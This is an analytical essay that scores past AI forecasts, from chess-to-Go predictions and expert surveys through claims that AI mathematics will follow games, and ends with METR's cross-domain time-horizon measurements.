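Deep Blue looked 12 plies ahead, with about 38 moves to choose from at each ply. It used only the first kind of pruning, so it had to search about 38<sup>6</sup>, or 3 billion, positions. To look equally far ahead, a Go program with 200 moves to choose from and both kinds of pruning would have to search about 200<sup>3</sup>, or 8 million.

Evaluation required more computation. Hsu thought the program might have to search between 1,000 and a million further positions for every end position to find out which stones would survive, so one move could require searching 8 trillion positions. He expected engineers to be able to build a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue by 2017. Newer chips, running 480 of them in parallel, and ten more years of progress in chipmaking would each contribute a hundredfold gain. His gut feeling was that a trillion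 positions per second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. At that speed, searching 8 trillion positions would take eight seconds, so his estimates are at least consistent with each other.

Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by looking 12 plies ahead. Hsu assumed that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players, so he used the same search depth for a champion-level Go program.

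The feasibility of Hsu's machine depended on a second assumption, which chess did not support. A Go board may hold more than ten groups of stones whose fates depend on one another, and working out all the combinations could require more computation than any computer could manage. Hsu proposed storing the result of each local fight and reusing it elsewhere in the search. Chess programmers had tried this and gained nothing, because the bookkeeping took as much time as it saved. Hsu argued, perhaps correctly, that it would work better on Go's larger board, where fights interfere with one another less.

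### Does AlphaGo count in favor of his method?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 months before Hsu's deadline and Ke Jie five months before it. The date was right.

David Silver and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind explained how the program worked in a Google Research post. One neural network, the policy network, proposed promising moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time, and then improved it through self-play. A second network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. A tree search used both networks to decide which moves to examine.

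Hsu defined brute force as the "substitution of search for judgment", but AlphaGo used judgment as well as search. Its policy network could beat the best existing Go programs, which built enormous search trees, without searching. Silver and Hassabis also wrote that Deep Blue had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo. If that comparison holds per second of play, AlphaGo needed less than one five-millionth of the search speed Hsu thought sufficient.

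Hsu's defenders could reply that his real dispute was with Go programmers who wrote human knowledge into their programs by hand. He was right about that, since AlphaGo had no handcrafted rules and used a great deal of computing power, much of it in training. In Jones's experiments with Hex, extra training could replace search during play, which suggests that training and search are two ways of using the same resource. Hsu also correctly identified the two obstacles, the number of moves to consider and the difficulty of evaluating positions. AlphaGo's policy network addressed the first, and its value network addressed the second. Hsu claimed only that engineers could build a champion by brute force, and AlphaGo's win does not show that his machine would have failed.

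The last point means that Hsu was not refuted, but it does not support his method, because an untested machine is not a success. The point about computing power is stronger, but a forecast that computers would win somehow, given enough power, does not depend on chess and implies no particular date. The 12-ply rule that linked chess to Go played no part in AlphaGo's victory. Hsu deserves credit for the date and for trusting computation over handwritten knowledge, but his success is not evidence that the relation between search depth and playing strength carries over from chess to Go.

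By 2014 the history of Go alone pointed to about the same date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, reported that the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. Grace had found that Go programs gained about one stone a year. At that rate the handicap would disappear in 2018, two years after the match against Lee Sedol. This calculation uses no chess data, although it has the benefit of hindsight, starts seven years later than Hsu's forecast and ignores a recent slowdown that Schaeffer and colleagues mentioned.

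### What chess contributed to Moravec's forecast

Moravec based his 1998 forecast of human-level AI on the human eye rather than on chess, although the same paper charts the rise in chess ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He then extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that a $1,000 machine would have that much power in the 2020s.

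Moravec later used chess to check his estimate that the brain's computing power is about 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, makes the same argument with 3%. This check could hardly fail. If Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the computing power, Moravec could have called one three-hundredth plausible. Only a machine that needed more than 100 million MIPS to match Kasparov would have contradicted his estimate.

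Chess mattered more to his claim that performance follows hardware. While most AI researchers had computers that ran at only about 1 MIPS, computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving. He expected machines to match people in more ordinary skills as powerful computers became cheap.

In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer. If it does, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? Computer chess came fairly close to that experiment and took forty years to succeed, so good hardware doesn't guarantee fast progress. In the same exchange, Moravec called it a "giant mistake" to seek full intelligence by imitating only conscious thought, as he believed Simon and Newell had. Chess and theorem proving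 are largely conscious work, so Moravec had reason not to extrapolate from them.

His dates also moved for reasons unrelated to chess. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo program could reach the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the late 1970s he expected it to take about twenty, if someone spent as much as the weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s his date was 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 computer, and in the 1990s it was about 2030 for a $1,000 computer. Over those years his estimate of the power needed rose a hundredfold, and he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant project.

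The deadline for cheap hardware has not passed, and Moravec's date for machines matching people at everything is later still. He compared computing power to a flood that had already reached chess and theorem proving and would cover locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another half century, by about 2048. His order looks right so far for physical work, given the poor results Margondai and colleagues cite for household robots.

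### Forecasts made without another domain

Go researchers avoided giving dates. In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues believed that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters, and a program did so 20 months later. Their forecast was too vague to score, but they predicted the method better than Hsu did. They favored Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out random games from a position and rates each move by how often it leads to a win, and they wanted to guide the random moves with a little knowledge of Go. AlphaGo used this kind of search and got its knowledge of Go from neural networks. Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years, but they named no experts, and DeepMind had an interest in making the problem sound hard.

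Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, extended a trend within one domain. Researchers test programs on several dozen old Atari video games and express the scores as a percentage of a human player's. In spring 2016 he fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the best median scores so far and predicted a median of 190 to 250% by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers reported scores near the bottom and the top of that range. The forecast succeeded, but it covered only seven months, and its range was wide enough to include both the line and the curve. Brundage judged the result by eye and admitted he might be biased.

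Around the end of 2016 Brundage also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so in December 2018, with the advantages in speed and vision described earlier. The Brier score, the usual measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so this result can't show whether his probabilities were accurate.

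In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) later compared their answers with events. The researchers had given AI a 50% chance of beating the best poker players by mid-2021. A program called Pluribus beat top players at Texas hold 'em two years earlier, in a result published in July 2019. The researchers had given the same chance of success at Atari games by late 2033, and DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark in March 2020. The true errors may be larger, because the survey asked when each feat would be feasible for a leading laboratory, which should come before anyone achieves it.

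Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2020 as the date for StarCraft. Zhang and colleagues counted only poker and Atari as achieved by the start of 2022, so by their count AI missed that date. The Asterisk article gives 2051 for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, does not settle whether AI has reached the Putnam milestone, but it makes 2051 look decades too late. A new survey of researchers in 2019 had already moved the Putnam date 29.3 years earlier.

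The way analysts combine the answers also affects the forecast. Asterisk's date for Atari is 2026, about seven years before the one Zhang and colleagues calculated. Both dates are too late, Asterisk's by six years and Zhang and colleagues' by over thirteen.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that the researchers had expected AI to achieve 3.92 of the survey's milestones by January 2022, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7. AI achieved two, so across the whole list the researchers were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. Counting only the milestones that AI achieved makes them look too pessimistic.

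### The scores

In the table, "too early" means the forecast date came before the milestone, and "too late" means it came after. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol counts as the Go milestone.

| Forecast | Source → target | What the forecaster carried over | Stated date | Outcome | Error of the date | Did the predicted mechanism work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Theorem proving and other early programs → chess | Speed of early progress with heuristics | By November 1967 | May 1997 | 29½ years too early | No |
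| Hut, in The New York Times, 1997 | Chess → Go | Limits of chess methods | About 2097 or later | March 2016 | About 81 years too late | Hut named none; Fotland's was partly right |
| Hsu, in IEEE Spectrum, 2007 | Chess → Go | Search depth needed to beat a champion | By October 2017 | March 2016 | None | No, though search and computing power helped |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina and computer prices → human-level AI | Computing power per unit of brain; chess only as support | 2020s for hardware, about 2048 for all skills | Open | Open | Open |
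| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2014 | Go only | Nothing | "Eventually" | March 2016 | Cannot be scored | Partly |
| Brundage, spring 2016 | Atari only | Nothing | Median of 190–250% by end of 2016 | Within the range | None | Named none |
| Brundage, about end of 2016 | StarCraft only | Nothing | 50% by end of 2018 | December 2018, with advantages | None | Partly |
| 2016 survey: poker | None stated | Nothing stated | Mid-2021 | July 2019 | 2 years too late | Named none |
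| 2016 survey: Atari | None stated | Nothing stated | Late 2033 | March 2020 | Over 13 years too late | Named none |
| 2016 survey: StarCraft | None stated | Nothing stated | 2020 | Not achieved by January 2022 | At least a year too early | Named none |
| 2016 survey: Putnam | None stated | Nothing stated | 2051 | Olympiad gold in 2025 suggests an earlier date | Probably decades too late | Named none |

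The cross-domain forecasts missed by many more years than the others, but they also looked further ahead, so it is fairer to compare the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one. Simon and Newell expected a wait of ten years, and it was almost forty, about four times as long. Hut expected a hundred years, and it took 19, about a fifth as long. The surveyed researchers expected Atari to take 17 years, and it took four, between a fifth and a fourth as long. By this measure, experts who cited no other domain did about as badly as people reasoning from chess.

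Only three of the cross-domain forecasts have outcomes, and one of those had the right date. Even if the three were independent, a 95% interval for the method's success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. They aren't independent, because Hut and Hsu forecast the same event from the same source domain. If AlphaGo had arrived three years later, Hsu's forecast would have been wrong and Hut's error would have hardly changed.

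People also tend to remember forecasts because of how they turned out. The reporter who had quoted Hut in 1997 repeated the quote after AlphaGo's win, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted. If ten people had each predicted a different breakthrough within ten years, and each had a 20% chance of being right by luck, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would seem prescient. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts partly because he had encountered the view that AI was prone to repeated hype. Anyone choosing examples can argue either way, using Simon's prediction to support that view or Hut's to oppose it.

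People also misremember the details of forecasts. The contemporary who laughed at Simon's prediction recalled it as part of a presidential address in 1956, but according to the published record it was part of a banquet speech in 1957. Brundage found it "a pain" to track down even his own forecasts from a single year and decided to publish future ones where he could find them.

Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to judge, and Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found it to be common in long-range forecasts. Hut said only that Go "may" take a century, so a defender could deny that he gave a date. Even the survey's narrower milestones cause disputes. One seems to have required an AI system to explain its moves in a game. A reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* thought ChatGPT already had that skill because it had explained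 its chess moves, although it then started making impossible ones.

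## From board games to mathematics

Some forecasters now argue that AI will become far better than people at mathematics because mathematics, like chess and Go, has fixed rules and results that a computer can check. Simon and Hut had little or no record of AI progress in the field they were forecasting. Mathematics has a good record, most of it from 2025 and 2026, so we can examine whether the comparison with games adds anything to it.

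### Three forecasts

Jacob Hilton, who connected task length to Elo ratings, gave the most careful version of the argument in 2025. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he called it a serious possibility that AI would be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics within 4 to 8 years (2029 to 2033). It might still do worse than people at most white-collar jobs for several years. By "vastly superhuman" he meant that an AI system could formally prove or disprove a statement within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have done so informally in about ten years. He gave no numerical probability, and he set aside the possibilities that AI would speed up its own development or that a catastrophe or an agreed slowdown would stop it.

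Only one of Hilton's three reasons draws on games. He observed that researchers have needed fairly little effort to build superhuman programs where a computer can easily score performance, as in board games and video games. His second reason was that AI had gone in four years from struggling with grade-school math problems to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Third, he thought developers could develop the tools they still lacked, which were a way to generate suitable practice problems and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal language. About a year later he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace of progress.

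Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, relied more heavily on Go. He spoke at a conference in New York in late May 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Hinton said AlphaGo began by imitating experts and far surpassed them once it generated its own training data. He thought AI could do the same in a closed system like mathematics, by making conjectures, testing them and learning from the failures. He predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, but gave no probability.

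Daniel Reeves titled a December 2025 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*. His general rule was that AI will beat humans at any task with clear enough criteria for success. He was more cautious in the text, where he called the fall of mathematics "just a matter of time" and allowed that AI might hit a wall first. He gave a 67% probability to a much narrower claim, that nobody would find a problem that he personally could solve and that three leading models could not.

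Only Hilton's milestone is specific enough to check, and even he didn't get his dates from games. Machines took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess and over 30 in Go, and nobody in this debate expects them to take that long in mathematics. These forecasters use games to argue which tasks machines can master, and they estimate the timing from recent progress in mathematics.

### Is a checked proof like a won game?

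Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker verifies that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, compared it in Asterisk to the game engine that determines whether AlphaGo has won. The comparison is very good in one respect. The checker doesn't need to be better at mathematics than the program it evaluates, so it can still score proofs that no human could have found.

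Reeves's newsletter has a small example that helps in judging such a score. A swimmer in a round lake wants to reach the shore before a man who runs along the bank faster than she swims, and the problem is to find the minimum speed she needs. She can circle near the center until he is directly opposite, then swim straight for the shore, which works if her speed is above 1/(1 + π), or about 24%, of his. Three leading models gave this plausible answer, but a slower swimmer can also escape. The models found a better answer once Reeves told them that one existed.

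Without a checker, a reader can also waste time on a bad proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the AI research institute Epoch AI that he had counted 12 or 13 new papers mentioning the Hodge conjecture over two months. All but one were nonsense, and most seemed to be the work of language models. In the worst case, he had to read to the middle of the paper to be sure that it was nonsense.

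But Lean only checks the statement that someone gives it. Compare two statements about prime numbers:

$$\forall n\,\exists p\,(p \text{ is prime and } p>n) \qquad\qquad \exists n\,\exists p\,(p \text{ is prime and } p>n)$$

The first statement means that for every number there is a larger prime, so there are infinitely many primes. The second means only that some prime is larger than some number, which is true because 3 is larger than 2. Lean will accept a correct proof of either, so a person has to notice that the second is not the famous theorem.

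The Yang–Mills problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The first part is to prove that a theory physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound, and the second is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part. The Lean version of the proof is about a million lines long, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

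Five physicists who reviewed the proof wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak, but the proof passed stronger tests that the physicists wrote themselves. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit pointed out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence" proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory, and he argued that this excluded OpenAI's proof. So experts disagreed about what the model had achieved even though the computer had accepted every step, whereas AlphaGo's win against Ke Jie was clear from the result of the match.

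This weakness matters less for training. Marblestone notes that when a model mistranslates a theorem into Lean and then proves it, the result is still a valid proof of a different statement, and a model can learn from it. The analogy therefore holds better for training a system than for confirming that it has reached a milestone.

### Practice without an opponent

Mathematics has no natural counterpart to self-play, because proving a theorem involves no opponent. If a program succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is a rough measure of how much it can learn from one attempt. The variance is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Self-play keeps p at 50% however strong the program becomes, because its opponent is a copy of itself. A program that works through a fixed list of problems will eventually always solve some and never solve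 the others, and it learns almost nothing from either group.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of the two systems behind the silver-medal result at the 2024 Olympiad, replaced the opponent with what Asterisk calls a "setter + solver" approach. One part of the system set problems and another tried to solve them. When a target problem was too hard, the system practiced on easier variants and worked its way up. The first missing ingredient Hilton identifies is a setter that covers most of the mathematics people care about.

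Developers can check the difficulty of the setter's problems by measuring how often the solver succeeds, but relevance is harder to ensure. A setter could produce endless problems of the right difficulty in an area of algebra that interests nobody. In Go, self-play always gives a program practice at the game it is meant to learn, yet it still left KataGo open to a tactic that an amateur could use. In the interview with Epoch AI, Litt said it was unclear how much success anyone had had with self-play in mathematics.

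Hinton suggested a different substitute. A language model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and the contradiction is a training signal that requires no new data. This signal is weaker than a lost game because it doesn't identify which belief or step is wrong, and a consistent set of beliefs can still be false. If the idea works, models could also use it to improve in history or medicine, and the resemblance between mathematics and Go would matter much less.

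### A bigger board, with new pieces

The larger choice of steps in mathematics is, on its own, a weak objection to extrapolating from board games. Go players choose from about 200 moves each turn, while a mathematician could use any known result or introduce a new definition, so the options can't be listed. But the number of moves in Go didn't stop AlphaGo, and language models can learn from the mathematical literature which steps deserve attention, much as AlphaGo learned from human games.

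Forecasting works well for problems where only the size of the search matters. Litt described conversations with computational number theorists who predict, with what he called reasonable accuracy, the year a problem will be solved by working out when computers will be fast enough. One example is writing a given whole number as the sum of three cubes, where mathematicians know the search method and roughly how hard each case is. These forecasts are like Hsu's, but they stay within one domain and the method doesn't change.

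Litt's better objection is that mathematicians keep inventing new kinds of objects, while the rules of Go stay the same. He could think of ten new versions of what a "space" is from the past ten years, including one from the theory of Gestalten that Peter Scholze is developing. A person builds intuition for such an object by spending months trying examples and special cases. Litt said that models could look up the paper but couldn't build this intuition without further training, and training a new model costs far more than asking a person to study the object. If he is right, AI will remain weakest in the newest areas of mathematics. Researchers could test this by giving a model problems about objects defined after its training ended.

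### Work that has no score

Lean can't check whether a theorem was worth proving. Litt named the signs of real research ability that he had not yet seen in AI: an interesting new definition, a conjecture about a new phenomenon, a new technique, and the beginnings of a theory. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* likewise finds current systems strong at recombining existing ideas and weak at building sustained new theory. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that his company's model Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

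Some researchers hope to construct a score for how interesting a conjecture is. According to Marblestone, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has suggested that an interesting conjecture compresses a great deal of mathematical knowledge into a short statement, and a program might be able to measure that compression. Marblestone presents this idea as preliminary. Such a score would also need testing against mathematicians' judgment, which can take years. Litt, for example, suggested deciding whether a proof contains a really new idea by waiting five years and counting the results that use it.

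How much this matters depends on the milestone. Hilton's AI system receives its problem from someone else, so it could be vastly superhuman by his definition without ever asking a good question. Hinton's forecast covers "all of math", which includes the theories and conjectures that the best mathematicians are famous for, as well as their proofs. Even Hilton's milestone may require new theory, because Litt expects a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need objects and theories that don't exist yet.

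### Litt changes his odds

In March 2025 Litt bet against rapid progress in a wager with Tamay Besiroglu, cofounder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, AI produces number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, was publishing in 2025. The AI must work without detailed guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which implies a 25% chance that AI would succeed.

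He still put the chance at about 25%, or a little higher, in the interview with Epoch AI, which seems to date from shortly before February 2026. In February he wrote that he now expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In April a prediction market on the same question stood at 63%.

Litt still thought that AI's mathematical abilities were uneven. He had already decided that the bet was a poor test of whether AI is better than people at mathematics as a whole. Some mathematicians publish in the *Annals* far more often than he does, he said, but he can still prove theorems that they can't, because people specialize and think differently. He saw each model as one more mathematician with strengths and weaknesses. The models were good at inequalities, where writing code helps, and poor at algebraic geometry. They also tended to solve the same problems,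 so several models together offered much less variety than several people. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) reports his view in September that some results were impressive but that models still struggled with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions.

One of his firmer predictions, that AI would solve no Millennium problem by itself within ten years, already looks wrong. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Whether the model worked alone is disputed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

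Litt and Hilton also disagree about whether AI will master mathematical research before other valuable work. Litt thought AI lacked the same abilities for both, such as spending six months on a task or learning something new along the way. If so, AI should master mathematics at about the same time as much other work. Hilton expects this to happen years earlier for mathematics because its results can be checked. If the results of autumn 2026 hold up while people still do most office work, Hilton will have been right about the order.

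### The results so far

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. In the interview with Litt, an Epoch AI researcher extended the trend in scores on the benchmark and guessed that models would saturate it by the end of the following year. Litt also expected models to saturate any test limited to what a person can do in a few hours. Some FrontierMath problems took longer than that to write, and one contributor spent two weeks of research on his.

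Litt doubts that such tests measure the same thing in models as in people. A person who lacks a fact has to reason toward it, while a model trained on the literature can often recall it. Epoch had some evidence for this. The people who wrote FrontierMath problems rated them for the background knowledge required, the length of the working and the creativity involved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background and working, but the creativity rating made no difference to its scores.

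First Proof tests models on research questions they can't have seen. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the first round in February, which gave entrants a week to answer ten questions. Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) reports that the best model in a later round, in June, scored 6 out of 10, short of what top mathematicians can do. With only ten questions, a 95% interval for its success rate runs from 26% to 88%. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution three months after that round.

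The answers to unsolved problems can't be in the training data, but solving a neglected problem may show mainly that somebody finally tried. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, some of them obscure. AI had solved only an easier version of number 124, and Litt noted that the paper posing it had 14 citations in almost thirty years. Number 1196 is more impressive. Nature (2026) reports that Liam Price, who has no formal mathematical training, got a solution from ChatGPT that used a strategy specialists found surprising. Litt was also impressed by an AI solution of Erdős's unit distance problem. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, had been settled with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that the proof had been checked in Lean.

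OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is by far the largest set of results, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the findings.

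If each group of results answers one problem, the model produced a publishable answer to about 9% of the problems. Its true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out minor results, or lower, because some proofs may be wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because readers had only just started checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Acceptance of the rest depends on experts being able to follow the argument, and some can't. One mathematician told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown out the paper on one of his favorite problems.

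The Navier–Stokes proof came with a Lean version, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team under Anders Hansen found that the Lean version didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. On 26 October, OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result along with a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast certain algorithms can be. It released the Kakeya proof and the disproof for experts to examine.

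None of this quite meets Hilton's definition, which requires an AI system to settle in a couple of hours any problem that a mathematician could settle in ten years. OpenAI's model needed 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, and nobody knows how many of the roughly 3,600 problems without a published answer a mathematician could have solved in ten years. However, Hilton's forecast window doesn't start until 2029.

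### Would this have happened without the likeness to games?

AlphaProof is the best evidence for the analogy in its strict form. DeepMind successfully trained it much as it had trained its Go and chess programs, with Lean in place of the game engine. But within a year, at the 2025 Olympiad, a general-purpose model surpassed it with proofs written in ordinary language. A reader of Hilton's forecast suspected that such models had learned to check informal proofs and that formal proofs had contributed little. Hilton agreed that formalization wasn't behind the recent results, though he thought that problems with known answers still mattered in training. If he is right, automatic scoring did help in mathematics, as it had in games, but it didn't require Lean or an opponent.

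The upward trend on FrontierMath fits this account, since every problem has a checkable answer. It also fits a simpler account, in which the models were improving at most things, including mathematics. Forecasting the scores doesn't require a comparison with chess, either. The Epoch AI researcher who expected saturation used only the benchmark's own trend.

The surprising solution to Erdős problem 1196 is not good evidence that mathematics is following the path of Go. Like AlphaGo's move 37, which commentators thought no human would have played, it surprised experts. But AlphaGo went beyond human play by practicing against itself, whereas a language model may surprise specialists simply because it has read more widely than any of them. Hinton's own example, an Erdős theorem that an AI proved with a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply, is not good evidence either, because it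 could have come about in the same way.

The Yang–Mills proof seems to have depended more on labor than on discovery. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He thought the second part, where no such groundwork exists, was still far off. For Navier–Stokes, Mint reports 17 hours of formalization and checking after the 88 hours of work on the solution, so Lean seems to have been used to check the finished solution. OpenAI may have used Lean much more in training, but it hasn't published enough about the model for outsiders to tell.

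Models' failures may be the best support for the analogy. If automatic scoring drives progress, models should improve quickly at proving things and slowly at choosing what to prove, and in 2026 both Litt and Brown described a gap of that sort. Litt's objection to the forecast therefore also supports its main premise. If progress instead comes mainly from general improvement, the gap should close as models get better. The gap may look wider than it is, though, because a computer can check a proof overnight, while mathematicians may need years to find out whether a new definition was a good one.

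## One measure applied to many domains

If AI models are getting better at most things, as one reading of the mathematics results suggests, their time horizons should grow at similar rates in very different fields. METR first measured time horizons only on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same measure to nine existing tests in fields including science, mathematics, computer use and driving.

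METR ran almost no new experiments for this comparison. It looked for tests that had public scores for many leading models and some record of how long people take to complete them. This made a broad comparison practical, but many of the human times are rough.

### From a test score to a task length

METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-curve as tasks get longer:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}\right)$$

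Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, c is the chance of guessing the right answer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues use for test scores. The slope β measures how much a task's length affects the model's chance of success. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.8.

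The guessing term, c, makes a large difference on multiple-choice tests. Guessing alone would score 25% on questions with four options, so a model that scores 40% can answer only about a fifth of them without guessing. With a slope of 0.6, its estimated horizon is a fifth of the questions' length, and it would be about three times as long without the correction. METR set c to zero for open questions and to 1/1000 for the AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

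The method of fitting depends on how detailed the published scores are. If there are scores for single tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR finds the h and β that make those results most probable (maximum likelihood). A single overall score can't determine both unknowns, so METR assumes a slope of 0.6 and finds the horizon at which the predicted average score equals the real one. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems with a much steeper slope, it overestimated how fast horizons were growing.

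METR dropped a test from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28%, and the horizon becomes nearly meaningless. A model that succeeds at 80% of ten-minute tasks has a horizon of 50 minutes if its slope is 0.6, but about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, if its slope is 0.1.

The human times came from many places:

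| Test | Subject | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | One METR researcher, who got 24 of 28 problems right |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | An estimate of how contestants should divide three hours among 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | The same researcher's typical times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
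| OSWorld | Operating desktop software | Lengths of recorded demonstrations |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Driving | Distance, at assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

For some tests, METR also adjusted the human times to account for failed attempts. On OSWorld, only 72% of human attempts succeeded, so METR divided the times by 0.72 to estimate how long it takes before somebody finishes the task.

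### Similar growth from very different levels

The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and coding, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. So the software trend was not peculiar to METR's own tasks.

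Computer use means operating programs and websites through the screen as a person would. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. Trouble controlling the mouse may explain part of the gap. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failed attempts they sampled, often after the model had planned the right steps. METR noted that this might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's text directly.

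METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. It called each result fairly noisy and put more weight on the overall pattern. That seems right, because the uncertainty is large even on METR's own tasks, where the data are best. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon there at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Error of that size could explain a twofold difference between domains, but a fiftyfold difference is far outside it.

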